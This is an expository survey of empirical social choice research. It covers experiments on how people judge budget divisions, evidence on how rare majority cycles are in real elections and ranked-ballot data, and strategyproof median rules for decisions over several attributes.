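To test issue symmetry, the researchers asked people to choose between two budgets, then moved the differences from the ideal to other items and asked again. One participant had an ideal of (30, 30, 40) and preferred (66, 5, 29) to (6, 60, 34). These budgets differ from the ideal by (+36, −25, −11) and (−24, +30, −6). Shifting the differences one place to the left gives (5, 19, 76) and (60, 24, 16). Each new budget is as far from the ideal as the one it replaced under any l_p distance, but the participant now chose the second budget. The sign-symmetry test instead turned every increase into a cut and every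 cut into an increase.

The issue poll had four groups of three matching comparisons, and 8 of 73 participants (11 per cent) were consistent in every group. The sign poll had six groups of two, and 3 of 61 (5 per cent) were consistent in every group. According to the paper's summary, fewer than 10 per cent of people were at least 90 per cent symmetric in both respects, but the paper reports the two tests as separate polls.

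These pass rates are hard to interpret without knowing what random or careless answers would produce. The last row of the table below assumes that everyone has perfectly symmetric preferences but makes a mistake in one answer in ten, which is close to the error rate in the star-shaped test.

| | Issue: passed all groups | Issue: share of groups consistent | Sign: passed all groups | Sign: share of groups consistent |
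|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11% | 49% | 5% | 60% |
| Random answers | 0.4% | 25% | 1.6% | 50% |
| Symmetric with slips | 28% | 73% | 30% | 82% |

Even if everyone had symmetric preferences, fewer than a third would pass with this rate of slips. The participants did worse than that, so slips at this rate can't fully explain the results. For slips to be the only cause, people would have had to make them on about 22 per cent of the issue questions and 28 per cent of the sign questions. Rates that high are possible, because the program chose the two budgets at random and some pairs would have been almost equally far from the ideal.

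A further poll provides better evidence against issue symmetry. It included only people who gave two items the same ideal amount. Someone with an ideal of (40, 30, 30) might choose between (40, 45, 15) and (40, 15, 45). These budgets are equally far from the ideal under every l_p distance, even if the effect of a change depends on the size of the item's ideal budget, so a person with symmetric preferences should have no reason to favour either item. Yet 16 of 31 participants (52 per cent, with an interval of 35 to 68) favoured the same item in at least nine of ten pairs. Only about 2 per cent would do so by chance. Careless answers cannot explain this result, because they make people look less consistent.

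Rounding could also explain this result. Participants had to enter multiples of 5, and many chose round divisions such as (40, 30, 30) or (50, 25, 25). Suppose someone who enters (40, 30, 30) would really like (40, 32, 28). That ideal is closer to (40, 45, 15) than to (40, 15, 45) under every l_p distance. This person would favour the second item in all ten pairs for the same reason, even though they judge budgets by a symmetric distance from their true ideal. The poll therefore shows that equal stated amounts do not mean equal concern, but it does not settle whether the cause is how people measure distance or the rounding of their ideals.

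Most people pass the single-peaked, star-shaped and peak-linear tests but fail the symmetry tests. These results are consistent, because people can be clear about which changes are improvements without treating a point as equally important wherever it goes. Suppose a person minds each point cut from defence twice as much as each point added, and cares less about changes to health in either direction. Moving a budget closer to this person's ideal on every item always improves it, and moving two budgets the same fraction of the way to the ideal does not change their order. This person's preferences therefore satisfy all three broader properties but violate both symmetries.

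### Distances with weights

One natural repair is to give each item its own weight. The distance of a budget from the ideal then becomes

a₁|p₁ − q₁|ʳ + a₂|p₂ − q₂|ʳ + a₃|p₃ − q₃|ʳ,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ show how much the person cares about each item. To test this, the researchers asked participants to rank three budgets, each of which gave 2x extra points to one item and took x from each of the others. Changing x multiplies all three distances by the same number, so the ranking should stay the same. It should also stay the same if x is negative and the budget cuts one item to fund the others, because the formula ignores the direction of a change.

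Only 7 of 37 participants (19 per cent, with an interval of 9 to 34) gave the same ranking in all four questions. Four random rankings would agree about once in 216 attempts, so some of the 7 probably have stable weights. The others' rankings may have varied because they wanted more for a favourite ministry. A person who ranks extra money for education first and cuts to education last reverses the ranking when increases are replaced by cuts, which this formula does not allow.

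Another way to repair the model is to weight cuts and increases differently but treat all items alike. If cuts have weight a and increases have weight b, a budget that cuts one item by 2x and raises the other two by x has a distance from the ideal proportional to 2ʳa + 2b. The reverse change has a distance proportional to 2ʳb + 2a. Under this model, a person should therefore make the same choice between these two budgets for every item and every amount. None of the 33 participants did so in all twelve pairs.

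This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the test can reject only versions in which r is not 1 and the weights a and b differ. If r is 1, the two distances are equal whatever the weights are, and if a and b are equal, the distances are equal for every r. In either case, people would be indifferent in all twelve pairs, so any answers would fit the model.

The answers in this poll were not random either. The amount for each item changed in four steps, and 22 of 34 participants switched their preference at most once per item as the amount grew. Random answers would produce this pattern only one time in eight. Perhaps some people accept a small concentrated cut but reject a large one, which a model with fixed weights cannot represent.

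The poll also tested a proposal by Gourvès and colleagues that people judge a budget by counting how many items get at least their ideal amount. Someone who did this would always accept one large cut in return for two small increases. Participants chose that option 50.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from random choice.

The obvious next candidate is a formula that gives each item one weight for cuts and another for increases. Amster and colleagues did not test it, and they do not know how to test it by asking people to choose between two budgets.

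### Two-year budgets and the triangle inequality

Every distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Checking whether people's judgments follow this rule requires adding two distances, but a choice between two budgets shows only which one a person prefers. Amster and colleagues tried to solve this problem by offering budgets for two consecutive years.

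Suppose the ideal is (30, 30, 40). Participants might choose between these two plans:

| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | (30, 30, 40) | (10, 40, 50) |
| Split | (20, 40, 40) | (20, 30, 50) |

The differences from the ideal add up to (−20, +10, +10) in both plans. If people's total dissatisfaction is the sum of each year's distance from their ideal, the triangle inequality implies that the split plan can never be better. The total distance under l_2 is 24.5 for the concentrated plan and 28.3 for the split plan, while under l_1 it is 40 for both.

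This reasoning fails if people want one year's budget to compensate for the other's. In a preliminary poll of 39 people, about two thirds always preferred their ideal budget in the free year to one that would have balanced a bad budget in the other year. The main poll screened out people who preferred balancing. The remaining 88 people chose the split plan 63 per cent of the time, and only 17 of them (19 per cent, with an interval of 12 to 29) met the researchers' criterion for the triangle inequality.

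The order of the years probably didn't cause this result. In the preliminary poll, most people wanted their ideal in the first year rather than the second. The concentrated plan provides that, so impatience should have made it more popular.

Amster and colleagues conclude that distances based on a norm, which include all the l_p distances, may not represent people's utilities well. That is true if utility has to equal the distance itself, but someone's dissatisfaction could instead grow with the square of the l_2 distance. This person would rank single-year budgets by l_2 distance and still prefer the split plan, because its squared distances add up to 400 and the concentrated plan's add up to 600. The two-year poll therefore suggests that people mind one large departure from their ideal more than two small ones. It cannot show whether they rank single-year budgets by distance, which is all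 that a Euclidean model of rankings assumes.

### City budgets, more items and other countries

The preference for splitting disappeared when the questions were about a city's budget, with 67 people choosing the split plan 50.4 per cent of the time. Amster and colleagues suggest that people care less about city services and so are more willing to accept a large cut to one of them. The wording also affected which model did best. With three items, most of the consistent participants favoured KL over l_2 for the national budget and l_2 over KL for the city.

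The broader properties were more stable. For city budgets, 91 per cent of answers were star-shaped and 96 per cent were single-peaked. But favouring one of two equally funded items was even more common than with ministries, with 26 of 31 participants doing so in at least nine of ten pairs.

Real budgets have many more items than these polls did, and the task quickly becomes difficult as items are added. The share of participations that failed the attention checks rose from 31 per cent with three items to 43 per cent with four and 48 per cent with five. Among those who passed, 91 per cent reached the 90 per cent mark for single-peakedness with three items, 73 per cent with four and 79 per cent with five. The larger polls had only about 30 participants each, so the apparent decline is uncertain. The single-peakedness figures also exclude everyone who found the task too hard to pass the checks.

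All the participants lived in Israel, and Amster and colleagues do not claim that their results hold elsewhere. People in another country may feel differently about defence or health, and voters in a city that already lets residents vote on budgets may have more practice. The researchers recommend testing voters' preferences locally before choosing a rule that depends on them. They also mention that one participant who fitted l_1 perfectly in the comparison with Leontief had co-written a paper that assumes l_1 preferences.

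### Voting by small changes to a budget

Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, used an easier task. They recruited more than 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to vote on the United States federal budget. In their procedure, voters take turns changing the budget to the version they like best within a set limit, each starting from the previous voter's result. The limit shrinks as the vote goes on, so the tenth voter can move the budget only a tenth as far as the first.

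The experiment compared limits based on l_1, l_2 and l_∞ distance. The l_∞ limit restricts the change to each item separately. Garg and colleagues proved that the right limit depends on how voters judge budgets. If everyone judges budgets by their l_2 distance from the ideal, an l_2 limit leads to the budget with the smallest average distance from the voters' ideals. An l_∞ limit does this if everyone uses l_1 distance, and an l_1 limit does if everyone uses l_∞ distance.

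The l_∞ limit also works for a much larger class of preferences, called separable, in which a voter's satisfaction is a sum of contributions from the individual items. Under this limit, changing one item does not reduce how much a voter can change another, so a voter with separable preferences can move every item towards their ideal amount. An item tends to rise while more voters want it higher than lower, and the process settles at the median ideal for each item.

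In the experiment, only the l_∞ version consistently settled on a single budget, while the l_1 and l_2 versions ended at several different ones. Garg and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people's preferences over budgets are separable. Leontief utility is not separable, because it depends only on the item that falls furthest short of the person's ideal, so the result agrees with Leontief utility's poor performance in the Israeli polls. KL preferences are separable, and so are preferences that give different weights to cuts and increases on each item.

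The l_∞ result cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It does not exclude l_2 either, since adding up squared differences gives the same ranking as l_2 and is separable. The evidence against everyone using l_2 is that the l_2 version did not settle on one budget, as it should have if they did. All of this evidence is indirect, because the experiment observed where groups of voters ended up and did not test each person's preferences. A separate limit for each item may also be easier to understand than a limit on the total, which could have helped the l_∞ version settle whatever people's preferences were.

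Garg and colleagues also found that voters were indifferent among large ranges of budgets, and that these ranges may be larger for items they cared about less. This fits the three-item polls in Israel, where hardly anyone chose consistently between similar options. Some answers that count against a model may therefore come from people who had no preference between the options.

Garg and colleagues also found that the design of the screen biased people's answers when they were asked for an ideal budget or for how much an item mattered. This affects the Israeli study more directly, because Amster and colleagues measured every difference from a stated ideal. A biased or rounded ideal could make a person with symmetric preferences look asymmetric.

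## How often majority cycles occur in practice

Majority cycles cannot occur when preferences fit an axis exactly, but they may or may not occur when the fit is poor. The political scientist William Riker thought cycles were nearly universal. In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), he argued that we seldom notice them because elections don't record how people rank all the alternatives.

If 25 voters rank the alternatives at random, there is no Condorcet winner about 8 per cent of the time with three alternatives, 24 per cent with five and 48 per cent with ten. These figures are a poor guide to real elections, because real rankings are often much closer to single-peaked than random ones.

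### Case studies and national surveys

In a 2014 review, Adrian Van Deemen found majority cycles in 9 to 10 per cent of 265 collective choices and concluded that the evidence could not settle whether cycles matter in practice (reported in Kurrild-Klitgaard, *Empirical social choice*, 2014). We can't treat this percentage as the rate for elections in general, because it combines many separate studies and researchers who find a cycle have more reason to publish than those who don't.

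Some of the known cases also rest on indirect evidence. Warren D. Smith compared head-to-head polls of the leading candidates in Romania's 2009 presidential election. He concluded that a cycle almost certainly existed, and that the official winner, Traian Băsescu, would have lost to at least two other candidates one-on-one. But opinion may have shifted between polls, and no ballots recorded voters' full rankings. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs.

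Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, looked for cycles more systematically, using surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. The 424,413 respondents had each rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings and treated equal ratings as ties. They assumed that a respondent who had rated only one of two parties preferred that one.

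None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 did, and that cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for groups under-represented in the survey. Cycles among lower-ranked parties were also rare, since only five of the 8,099 groups of three parties or candidates had a cycle.

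Filling in each missing rating with the party's median rating did not meaningfully change the number of cycles, although it could change which party won. Barbaro and Kurella also drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of these samples produced a cycle.

A study by Desai and Kalandrakis found a weak Condorcet winner, meaning a party that no other party beats, in all 196 parliamentary elections it examined. In the vast majority of them it found no strict Condorcet winner, meaning a party that beats all the others outright. The paper that cites this study differs on how often there is a strict winner, but both found that there is nearly always a weak one.

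### Ranked ballots and online polls

Ranked-choice elections provide actual ballots instead of survey answers. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) counts Condorcet winners in three collections of elections and in polls from a free online voting service.

| Data | Number | Average candidates | Average voters | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% |
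| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.6% |

(The averages for the online polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner.)

Other counts of ranked-choice elections give similar results. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports that 13 of 1,171 elections had no Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson, whose collection overlaps heavily with Todd and Volić's, found a Condorcet winner in more than 99 per cent of elections after reducing each to three candidates. That reduction hides any cycle involving an eliminated candidate.

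The online polls lack a Condorcet winner much more often, partly because they are small. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17 per cent of polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100 and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300. In small groups, two alternatives can also tie for first place, which leaves no strict Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle.

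Boehmer and Schaar counted these ties separately in their 6,000 profiles of 30 ballots and 15 candidates. Where rankings were incomplete, they had deleted voters and candidates until every remaining voter ranked every remaining candidate. Of these profiles, 86 per cent had a strict Condorcet winner and another 8 per cent had only a weak one, so ties explained more than half of the cases without a strict winner. The exception was the city rankings, where the "voters" are indicators such as pollution. Only 37 per cent of those profiles had a strict Condorcet winner, and 35 per cent had neither a strict nor a weak one.

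The 2021 election for a seat on the Minneapolis city council was one of the two American elections without a Condorcet winner. By Todd and Volić's count, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. McCune and Wilson put Worlobah's margin over Arab at 19, with 4,056 votes to 4,037. On either count, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner if ten voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead.

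Incomplete ballots could easily have decided such a close result. McCune and Wilson's totals imply that 32 per cent of the 8,915 ballots named only one of these three candidates. For some of their analyses, they completed ballots like these in proportion to the rankings of other voters with the same favourite. For example, if 30 voters rank the candidates abc and 20 rank them acb, 100 ballots that name only a become 60 abc ballots and 40 acb ballots. Applied to Minneapolis, this method gives margins of roughly 180, 215 and 175 votes, which makes the cycle clearer. But voters who name only one candidate may not share the views of those who rank more.

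The other American case was a school board election in Oakland in 2022, with margins of 557, 299 and 46 votes.

### Why majorities stay consistent without an axis

Single-peakedness is stricter than necessary to avoid cycles. Value restriction, a weaker condition that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1966, requires only that every group of three alternatives include one that is never ranked first, never ranked second or never ranked last among the three. Single-peaked profiles meet this condition because the middle alternative of the three on the axis is never ranked last.

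A profile violates value restriction if three voters hold the rankings in Condorcet's cycle, even if thousands of others disagree with them. Barbaro and Kurella point out that large data sets contain almost every possible ranking, so the condition rarely holds. Only 383 of Boehmer and Schaar's 6,000 profiles (6 per cent) satisfied it, so value restriction cannot explain why so many more had a Condorcet winner.

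A version that Michel Regenwetter, A. A. J. Marley and Bernard Grofman published in 2003 takes account of how many voters hold each ranking. A voter with the ranking abc and one with cba disagree about every pair, so removing both leaves every majority margin unchanged. Net value restriction applies Sen's condition to the rankings that remain after all such opposites have cancelled out. The following profile has 19 voters:

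| Ranking | Voters | Opposite ranking | Voters | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 6 | cba | 4 | 2 with abc |
| bca | 3 | acb | 2 | 1 with bca |
| bac | 3 | cab | 1 | 2 with bac |

All six rankings of a, b and c occur, so the profile is neither single-peaked nor value-restricted. But after voters with opposite rankings cancel out, none of the five remaining voters ranks b last, so the profile satisfies net value restriction and has no majority cycle. In the full profile, b beats a by 10 votes to 9 and c by 12 to 7, and a beats c by 11 to 8.

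Cancelling can also leave exactly the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle. There is still no majority cycle if one ranking has more voters than the other two combined, as in the earlier example with three abc voters, one bca and one cab. These are the only two ways a profile with three alternatives and an odd number of voters can avoid a cycle. With more alternatives, it is enough to check every group of three, because any larger majority cycle without ties contains a cycle of three.

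This helps to explain why an electorate with a left and a right rarely has cycles. If a is on the left, b in the centre and c on the right, many left-wing voters rank them abc and many right-wing voters rank them cba, and these rankings largely cancel out. There is then no cycle as long as bac is at least as common as cab, and bca at least as common as acb. So some voters can rank the centre candidate last without causing a cycle, provided enough others rank that candidate first.

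A majority cycle can occur even when most voters' rankings fit a single axis. Suppose three voters rank the options abc, three rank them bca and one ranks them cab. Six of the seven fit the axis a, b, c, yet a beats b by four to three, b beats c by six to one, and c beats a by four to three. No two of these voters hold opposite rankings, so no two cancel each other out in the pairwise counts.

Barbaro and Kurella found that respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from them on the left–right scale, and that this distance alone accounted for about half the variation in ratings. But a single dimension seldom described all the ratings, which needed two dimensions in 34 per cent of elections and three in 49 per cent. Cycles were almost absent even though most electorates did not fit a line.

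The 2017 Dutch election shows how this can happen even when the results are close. Among three of the main parties, about 80 per cent of respondents had single-peaked preferences. The centrist D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat GroenLinks, a green party, by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle. But a shift away from the VVD would help GroenLinks and also increase D66's lead, so one reversal tends to make the other less likely. Only respondents who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third contribute to both reversals, and just 50 of the 938 did so.

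A cycle would also arise if GroenLinks overtook D66 and the other two results stayed the same. Barbaro and Kurella do not examine that possibility in the same way, but their new samples allowed for it, and they found that the existence of a Condorcet winner was robust.

### Behavioural social choice and uncertain winners

Regenwetter helped found behavioural social choice, which tests theories of voting against data on people's actual preferences. In a 2002 paper, Regenwetter, James Adams and Grofman based their calculations on surveys instead of assuming that every ranking was equally likely. They asked how well the majority preferences in a sample represent those of the population it came from. Even a clear Condorcet winner in the sample may not be the Condorcet winner in the population.

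Uncertainty about which party is the Condorcet winner can be much more common than cycles. In the survey after Germany's 2013 election, 799 respondents rated the Christian Democrats above the Social Democrats and 772 did the opposite. The Social Democrats became the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of Barbaro and Kurella's new samples. None of the samples had a cycle, so there is hardly any doubt that a Condorcet winner existed.

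Regenwetter and other co-authors also studied elections of the American Psychological Association. Boehmer and Schaar report that Popov, Popova and Regenwetter found no strict Condorcet winner in 6.7 per cent of elections in one data set and in less than 0.3 per cent in each of the others.

### Strategic voting and computation

The rarity of cycles weakens one argument for requiring preferences to fit an axis exactly, namely that this ensures a Condorcet winner in large elections. The data suggest that such elections nearly always have one anyway.

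The rarity of elections without a Condorcet winner also makes some other problems rare. In *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016) used theory, simulations and data to study two of them. In one, a rule elects a candidate who would lose to every other candidate head to head. In the other, removing losing candidates changes the result. Under a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, either problem can happen only when there is no such winner, so each is at least as rare as elections without one.

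Some voting rules can fail to elect the Condorcet winner even when one exists. In the collection of 1,171 elections, ranked-choice voting would have failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 52, regardless of how many candidates voters could rank. That is four times the number of elections without a Condorcet winner, although most elections in the collection filled several seats. Ranked-choice voting does better in American political elections, where *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) concludes that it almost always selects the Condorcet winner.

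The absence of cycles in honest preferences does not make a rule strategyproof either. In the 19-voter profile, b is the Condorcet winner and so wins under the minimax rule, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the narrowest. If four of the six abc voters report acb instead, c beats b by 11 votes to 8, which creates a cycle. The four voters then get their favourite, a, whose only defeat is by one vote, while b and c each have a defeat by three. Rejecting every ballot that doesn't fit the axis a, b, c would prevent this, but it would also exclude the three honest ballots that rank b last.

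Most recorded elections used rules that do not reward voters for creating a cycle, so they may understate how often cycles would occur under rules that do. Barbaro and Kurella try to avoid this problem by using survey ratings, which they think are largely honest, but they warn that changing the electoral rules could encourage strategic voting and so produce cycles.

The shortcuts for computing the Kemeny, Young and Dodgson rules work whenever majority preferences have no ties or cycles, even if the profile is not single-peaked on any axis. But the fast methods for choosing a Chamberlin–Courant committee and for learning a voter's ranking still require single-peaked preferences.

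### Small groups and open-ended choices

Committees, boards and cabinets often vote on proposals in pairs, so the chair has the most power to exploit a cycle. According to Kurrild-Klitgaard, Van Deemen found relatively few studies of such groups. Malthe Munkøe examined how parties chose mayors after the 2009 Danish local elections and judged that the parties' preferences were probably cyclical in 4 of 97 cases. That share is higher than in large elections, but the number of cases is small and Munkøe had to infer the parties' preferences.

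Elections also offer voters only a few alternatives, which parties and nomination rules have already selected. A group that can propose any policy has many more. Dividing a budget among three items in steps of 5 per cent allows 231 budgets, whereas the recorded elections had an average of five to seven candidates. The theorems that predict widespread cycles in several dimensions concern such open-ended choices, so the near-absence of cycles among a handful of candidates is only weak evidence against that prediction.

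## The case for decision rules built on a few attributes

A group that is choosing a budget, a timetable or a building plan may have hundreds of options, far more than anyone would rank. Often the options differ in only a few respects, so a decision rule could ask people about those respects instead. Sui and colleagues favour this approach because the Dublin ballots fitted two axes so much better than one. They expect models with several axes to make single-peakedness useful in more practical problems, including the design of voting rules. The argument has four steps:

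- A single line describes most people's preferences badly.
- If preferences can take any form, good decision rules are impossible or costly.
- A few attributes describe preferences better than a line does.
- A few attributes still leave enough structure for efficient decisions.

A decision rule can be efficient in three senses. It may need little information from each voter, or a computer may be able to find its outcome quickly. It may also produce outcomes that economists call efficient, or Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. A rule can be efficient in one of these senses and not in the others.

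The ballots support the first step, at least for complete rankings, since the best single axis fitted fewer than 3 per cent of those rankings in each Dublin constituency. But this poor fit does little harm to majority voting in large elections, because they nearly always have a Condorcet winner anyway.

The second step is partly about worst cases. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a voter can sometimes gain by lying, but not how often, and the Kemeny ranking is easy to find whenever majority preferences have no ties or cycles. The need to ask voters many questions is harder to avoid. If any ranking is possible, learning one voter's complete ranking of the 231 ways to divide a budget among three items in steps of 5 per cent can take nearly 1,500 yes-or-no questions, while eight are enough to identify the voter's favourite.

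The third and fourth steps are in tension. Two axes fitted 66 and 47 per cent of the complete Dublin ballots, partly because the bounding-box rule excludes so little. The case for a few attributes therefore depends on how much a decision rule can achieve with such a weak assumption.

### Taking the median of each attribute

Suppose three councillors are deciding how much to change the parks and roads budgets, which they can set independently. Ada wants no change to either. Ben wants 12 million more for parks and no change for roads. Cleo wants 6 million more for parks and 9 million more for roads. Written as (parks, roads) in millions, their ideal points are (0, 0), (12, 0) and (6, 9).

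The simplest rule takes the median separately on each attribute. The middle number is 6 for parks and 0 for roads, so the outcome is (6, 0). Border and Jordan studied rules of this kind in 1983, and Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti extended them in 1993 to all preferences that satisfy the bounding-box rule. As on a single line, the designer can add fixed votes on each attribute. Each councillor reports only two numbers, and anyone can work out the result by hand.

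Each median works as it does on a single line, so a voter's false report can move the median only away from that voter's ideal. The honest outcome therefore lies in the box between the voter's ideal and the outcome of the false report, and under the bounding-box rule the voter prefers the honest outcome.

Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, proves the converse for groups choosing an interval, such as the start and end of a meeting. If a rule depends only on voters' ideals and the honest outcome ever falls outside this box, some voter with permitted preferences can gain by lying.

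A voter whose preferences satisfy the bounding-box rule has no reason to lie, even if nobody else's preferences satisfy it. A partial fit is therefore useful, because if two thirds of the voters fit the chosen attributes, they can safely be honest. However, the attributes have to be fixed before the vote, whereas Sui and colleagues chose their axes after seeing the ballots.

The choice of attributes also affects the outcome. Suppose the council instead votes on the total increase and on how much more parks should get than roads. The councillors' ideal totals are 0, 12 and 15, with a median of 12. Their ideal differences are 0, 12 and −3, with a median of 0. Each budget now rises by 6 million, whereas roads got no increase under the first procedure. If the councillors judge outcomes by straight-line distance, none of them can gain by misreporting under either procedure. Whoever chooses the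 attributes can therefore influence the result even when everyone reports honestly.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, collect theorems showing that few other rules are available when an odd number of voters judge points on a plane by straight-line distance. A rule that is strategyproof, treats all voters alike and respects unanimous agreement must take medians along some pair of perpendicular axes, with one fewer fixed vote than there are voters. If its outcomes must also be Pareto efficient, it can have no fixed votes.

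Goel and Hann-Caruthers also calculated how much the voters' total distance from the median can exceed the smallest possible total. With three voters, the excess is at most 12 per cent. For the councillors, the total is 21, compared with a minimum of about 19.4. The worst case rises towards 41 per cent as the number of voters grows, but no other strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and doesn't use chance has a lower worst case.

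### Outcomes that everyone would change

With three attributes, the median can be an outcome that everyone would like to change. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the ideal points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Suppose these belong to three people dividing a budget, each of whom wants to spend all of it on a different item. For each item, two of the three people want to spend nothing on it, so the median is (0, 0, 0). This spends none of the budget, although the shares are supposed to add up to 1.

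Even if the group could leave the money unspent, it might not want to. The table compares spending nothing with an equal split. The distances are the same for all three people.

| Distance measure | From the ideal to (0, 0, 0) | From the ideal to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | Everyone prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 1 | 1.33 | Spending nothing |
| l_2 | 1 | 0.82 | The equal split |
| l_∞ | 1 | 0.67 | The equal split |

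The median on each attribute is always Pareto efficient if voters judge outcomes by l_1 distance and every combination of attribute levels is available. A voter's l_1 distance is the sum, over all attributes, of the differences between the outcome and the voter's ideal. The median minimises the voters' total difference on each attribute, so it also minimises the sum of their l_1 distances. An outcome that was better for one voter and no worse for the rest would make that sum smaller, so no such outcome exists. However, very few people in the Israeli budget experiments seemed to judge budgets by l_1 distance.

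Yu's work on intervals helps explain why two attributes cause less trouble than three. Suppose three people are scheduling a meeting, and their ideal times are 9:00 to 12:00, 10:00 to 17:00 and 14:00 to 16:00. The median start is 10:00 and the median end is 16:00. These medians always give a possible meeting, because each person's ideal meeting ends after it starts, so the median end cannot come before the median start.

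Suppose somebody proposes a meeting that starts and ends later than the median meeting. With an odd number of people, n, at most (n − 1)/2 of them want a later start than the median, and at most (n − 1)/2 want a later end. Together the two groups contain at most n − 1 people, so at least one person wants neither change. For that person, the median meeting lies between their ideal and the proposed one, so the proposal makes them worse off. The same counting works for every other combination of earlier and later times.

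With three attributes, three such groups can include everybody. In the budget example, each person wants to raise spending on one item, so nobody objects to the general direction of the change. Yu reports that Nehring and Puppe found that with more than two attributes, rules that are both strategyproof and Pareto efficient are almost dictatorial in a broad class of models.

An even number of voters can cause problems with as few as two attributes. If half the voters have an ideal of (1, 0) and half have an ideal of (0, 1), taking the lower of the two middle values on each attribute gives (0, 0), but everyone is closer to (½, ½) in straight-line distance. Yu proves that for intervals and an even number of people, no strategyproof rule that treats people alike is always Pareto efficient. With an odd number, the ordinary median is the only rule that meets all three conditions.

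Groups of voters can also gain by misreporting together, which they cannot do under the median on a single line. If Ada and Cleo both report (2, 3), that becomes the outcome because they are two of the three voters. It is closer to both their ideals than (6, 0) is. Ada accepts some spending on roads in return for a smaller parks budget, and Cleo does the opposite. Yu shows that the only interval rules that prevent such deals either fix one end of the interval in advance or respond to only one person's report.

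### Repairs for budgets with a fixed total

Rescaling the medians so that they add up to the whole budget can reward lying. Suppose three people have ideal budgets of (60, 30, 10), (30, 10, 60) and (40, 50, 10), in percentages. The medians are 40, 30 and 10, which become 50, 37.5 and 12.5 after rescaling. If the first person reports (70, 20, 10) instead, the rescaled medians are about 57, 29 and 14. This result is closer to the first person's ideal under l_1, l_2 and l_∞.

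Another solution is to choose the budget that adds up correctly and has the smallest total l_1 distance from people's ideals. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) reports that this rule is strategyproof and Pareto efficient and treats voters alike, if voters judge budgets by l_1 distance. The rule still sometimes needs a tie-breaker. For example, when each of three people wants to spend everything on a different item, every budget that adds up to 1 has a total distance of 4.

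For voters who use l_2 distance, the obvious choice is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance from their ideals. For the three people who each favour one item, it is the equal split. The geometric median never breaks the budget, because it always lies between the voters' ideals. El-Mhamdi and colleagues study it because machine-learning systems use it to combine contributions from many users, some of whom may be dishonest.

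If each voter pulls the outcome towards their ideal with the same force, the geometric median is the point where the pulls cancel out. Exaggerating along the line from the outcome to one's ideal changes nothing, because the force is the same at any distance. But a voter can gain by pulling in a slightly different direction. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that there is no limit to the factor by which this can reduce the voter's distance from the outcome.

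A voter can gain the most from misreporting only if their ideal is in a very precise place. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that when many voters' reports are drawn independently from a suitable distribution, the possible gain has a limit that depends on the distribution. They also warn of a vicious cycle. A strategic voter does best by moving their report towards the attribute on which the others disagree most, which encourages others to do the same until everyone is effectively voting on that attribute alone.

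### Majority cycles on a plane

Majority cycles can occur with two attributes, though a single line prevents them. Suppose the three councillors consider three packages. The table shows the straight-line distance of each package from each councillor's ideal.

| Package (parks, roads) | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = (2, 3) | 3.6 | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| y = (8, 0) | 8.0 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| z = (8, 6) | 10.0 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

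Ada ranks the packages xyz, Ben ranks them yzx and Cleo ranks them zxy. x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two votes to one.

The median outcome, (6, 0), is not a Condorcet winner either, because Ada and Cleo both prefer x to it. But it is stable if the council votes on one attribute at a time, since two councillors oppose any change to parks alone and two oppose any change to roads alone. The attribute-wise median avoids cycles because the council never compares whole packages. However, a majority may prefer another package to the one the council adopts.

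On a plane, there is rarely a point that no majority would leave. If some line through a point has more than half of the voters' ideals strictly on one side, a small step towards that side, at right angles to the line, brings the outcome closer to all those voters. If no such line exists, no other point can beat it. *On beta-Plurality Points in Spatial Voting Games* (2020) describes an equivalent condition, named after the economist Charles Plott, which requires the voters' ideals to be arranged symmetrically. In the simplest case, the stable point is one voter's ideal, and the other ideals lie in pairs in exactly opposite directions from it.

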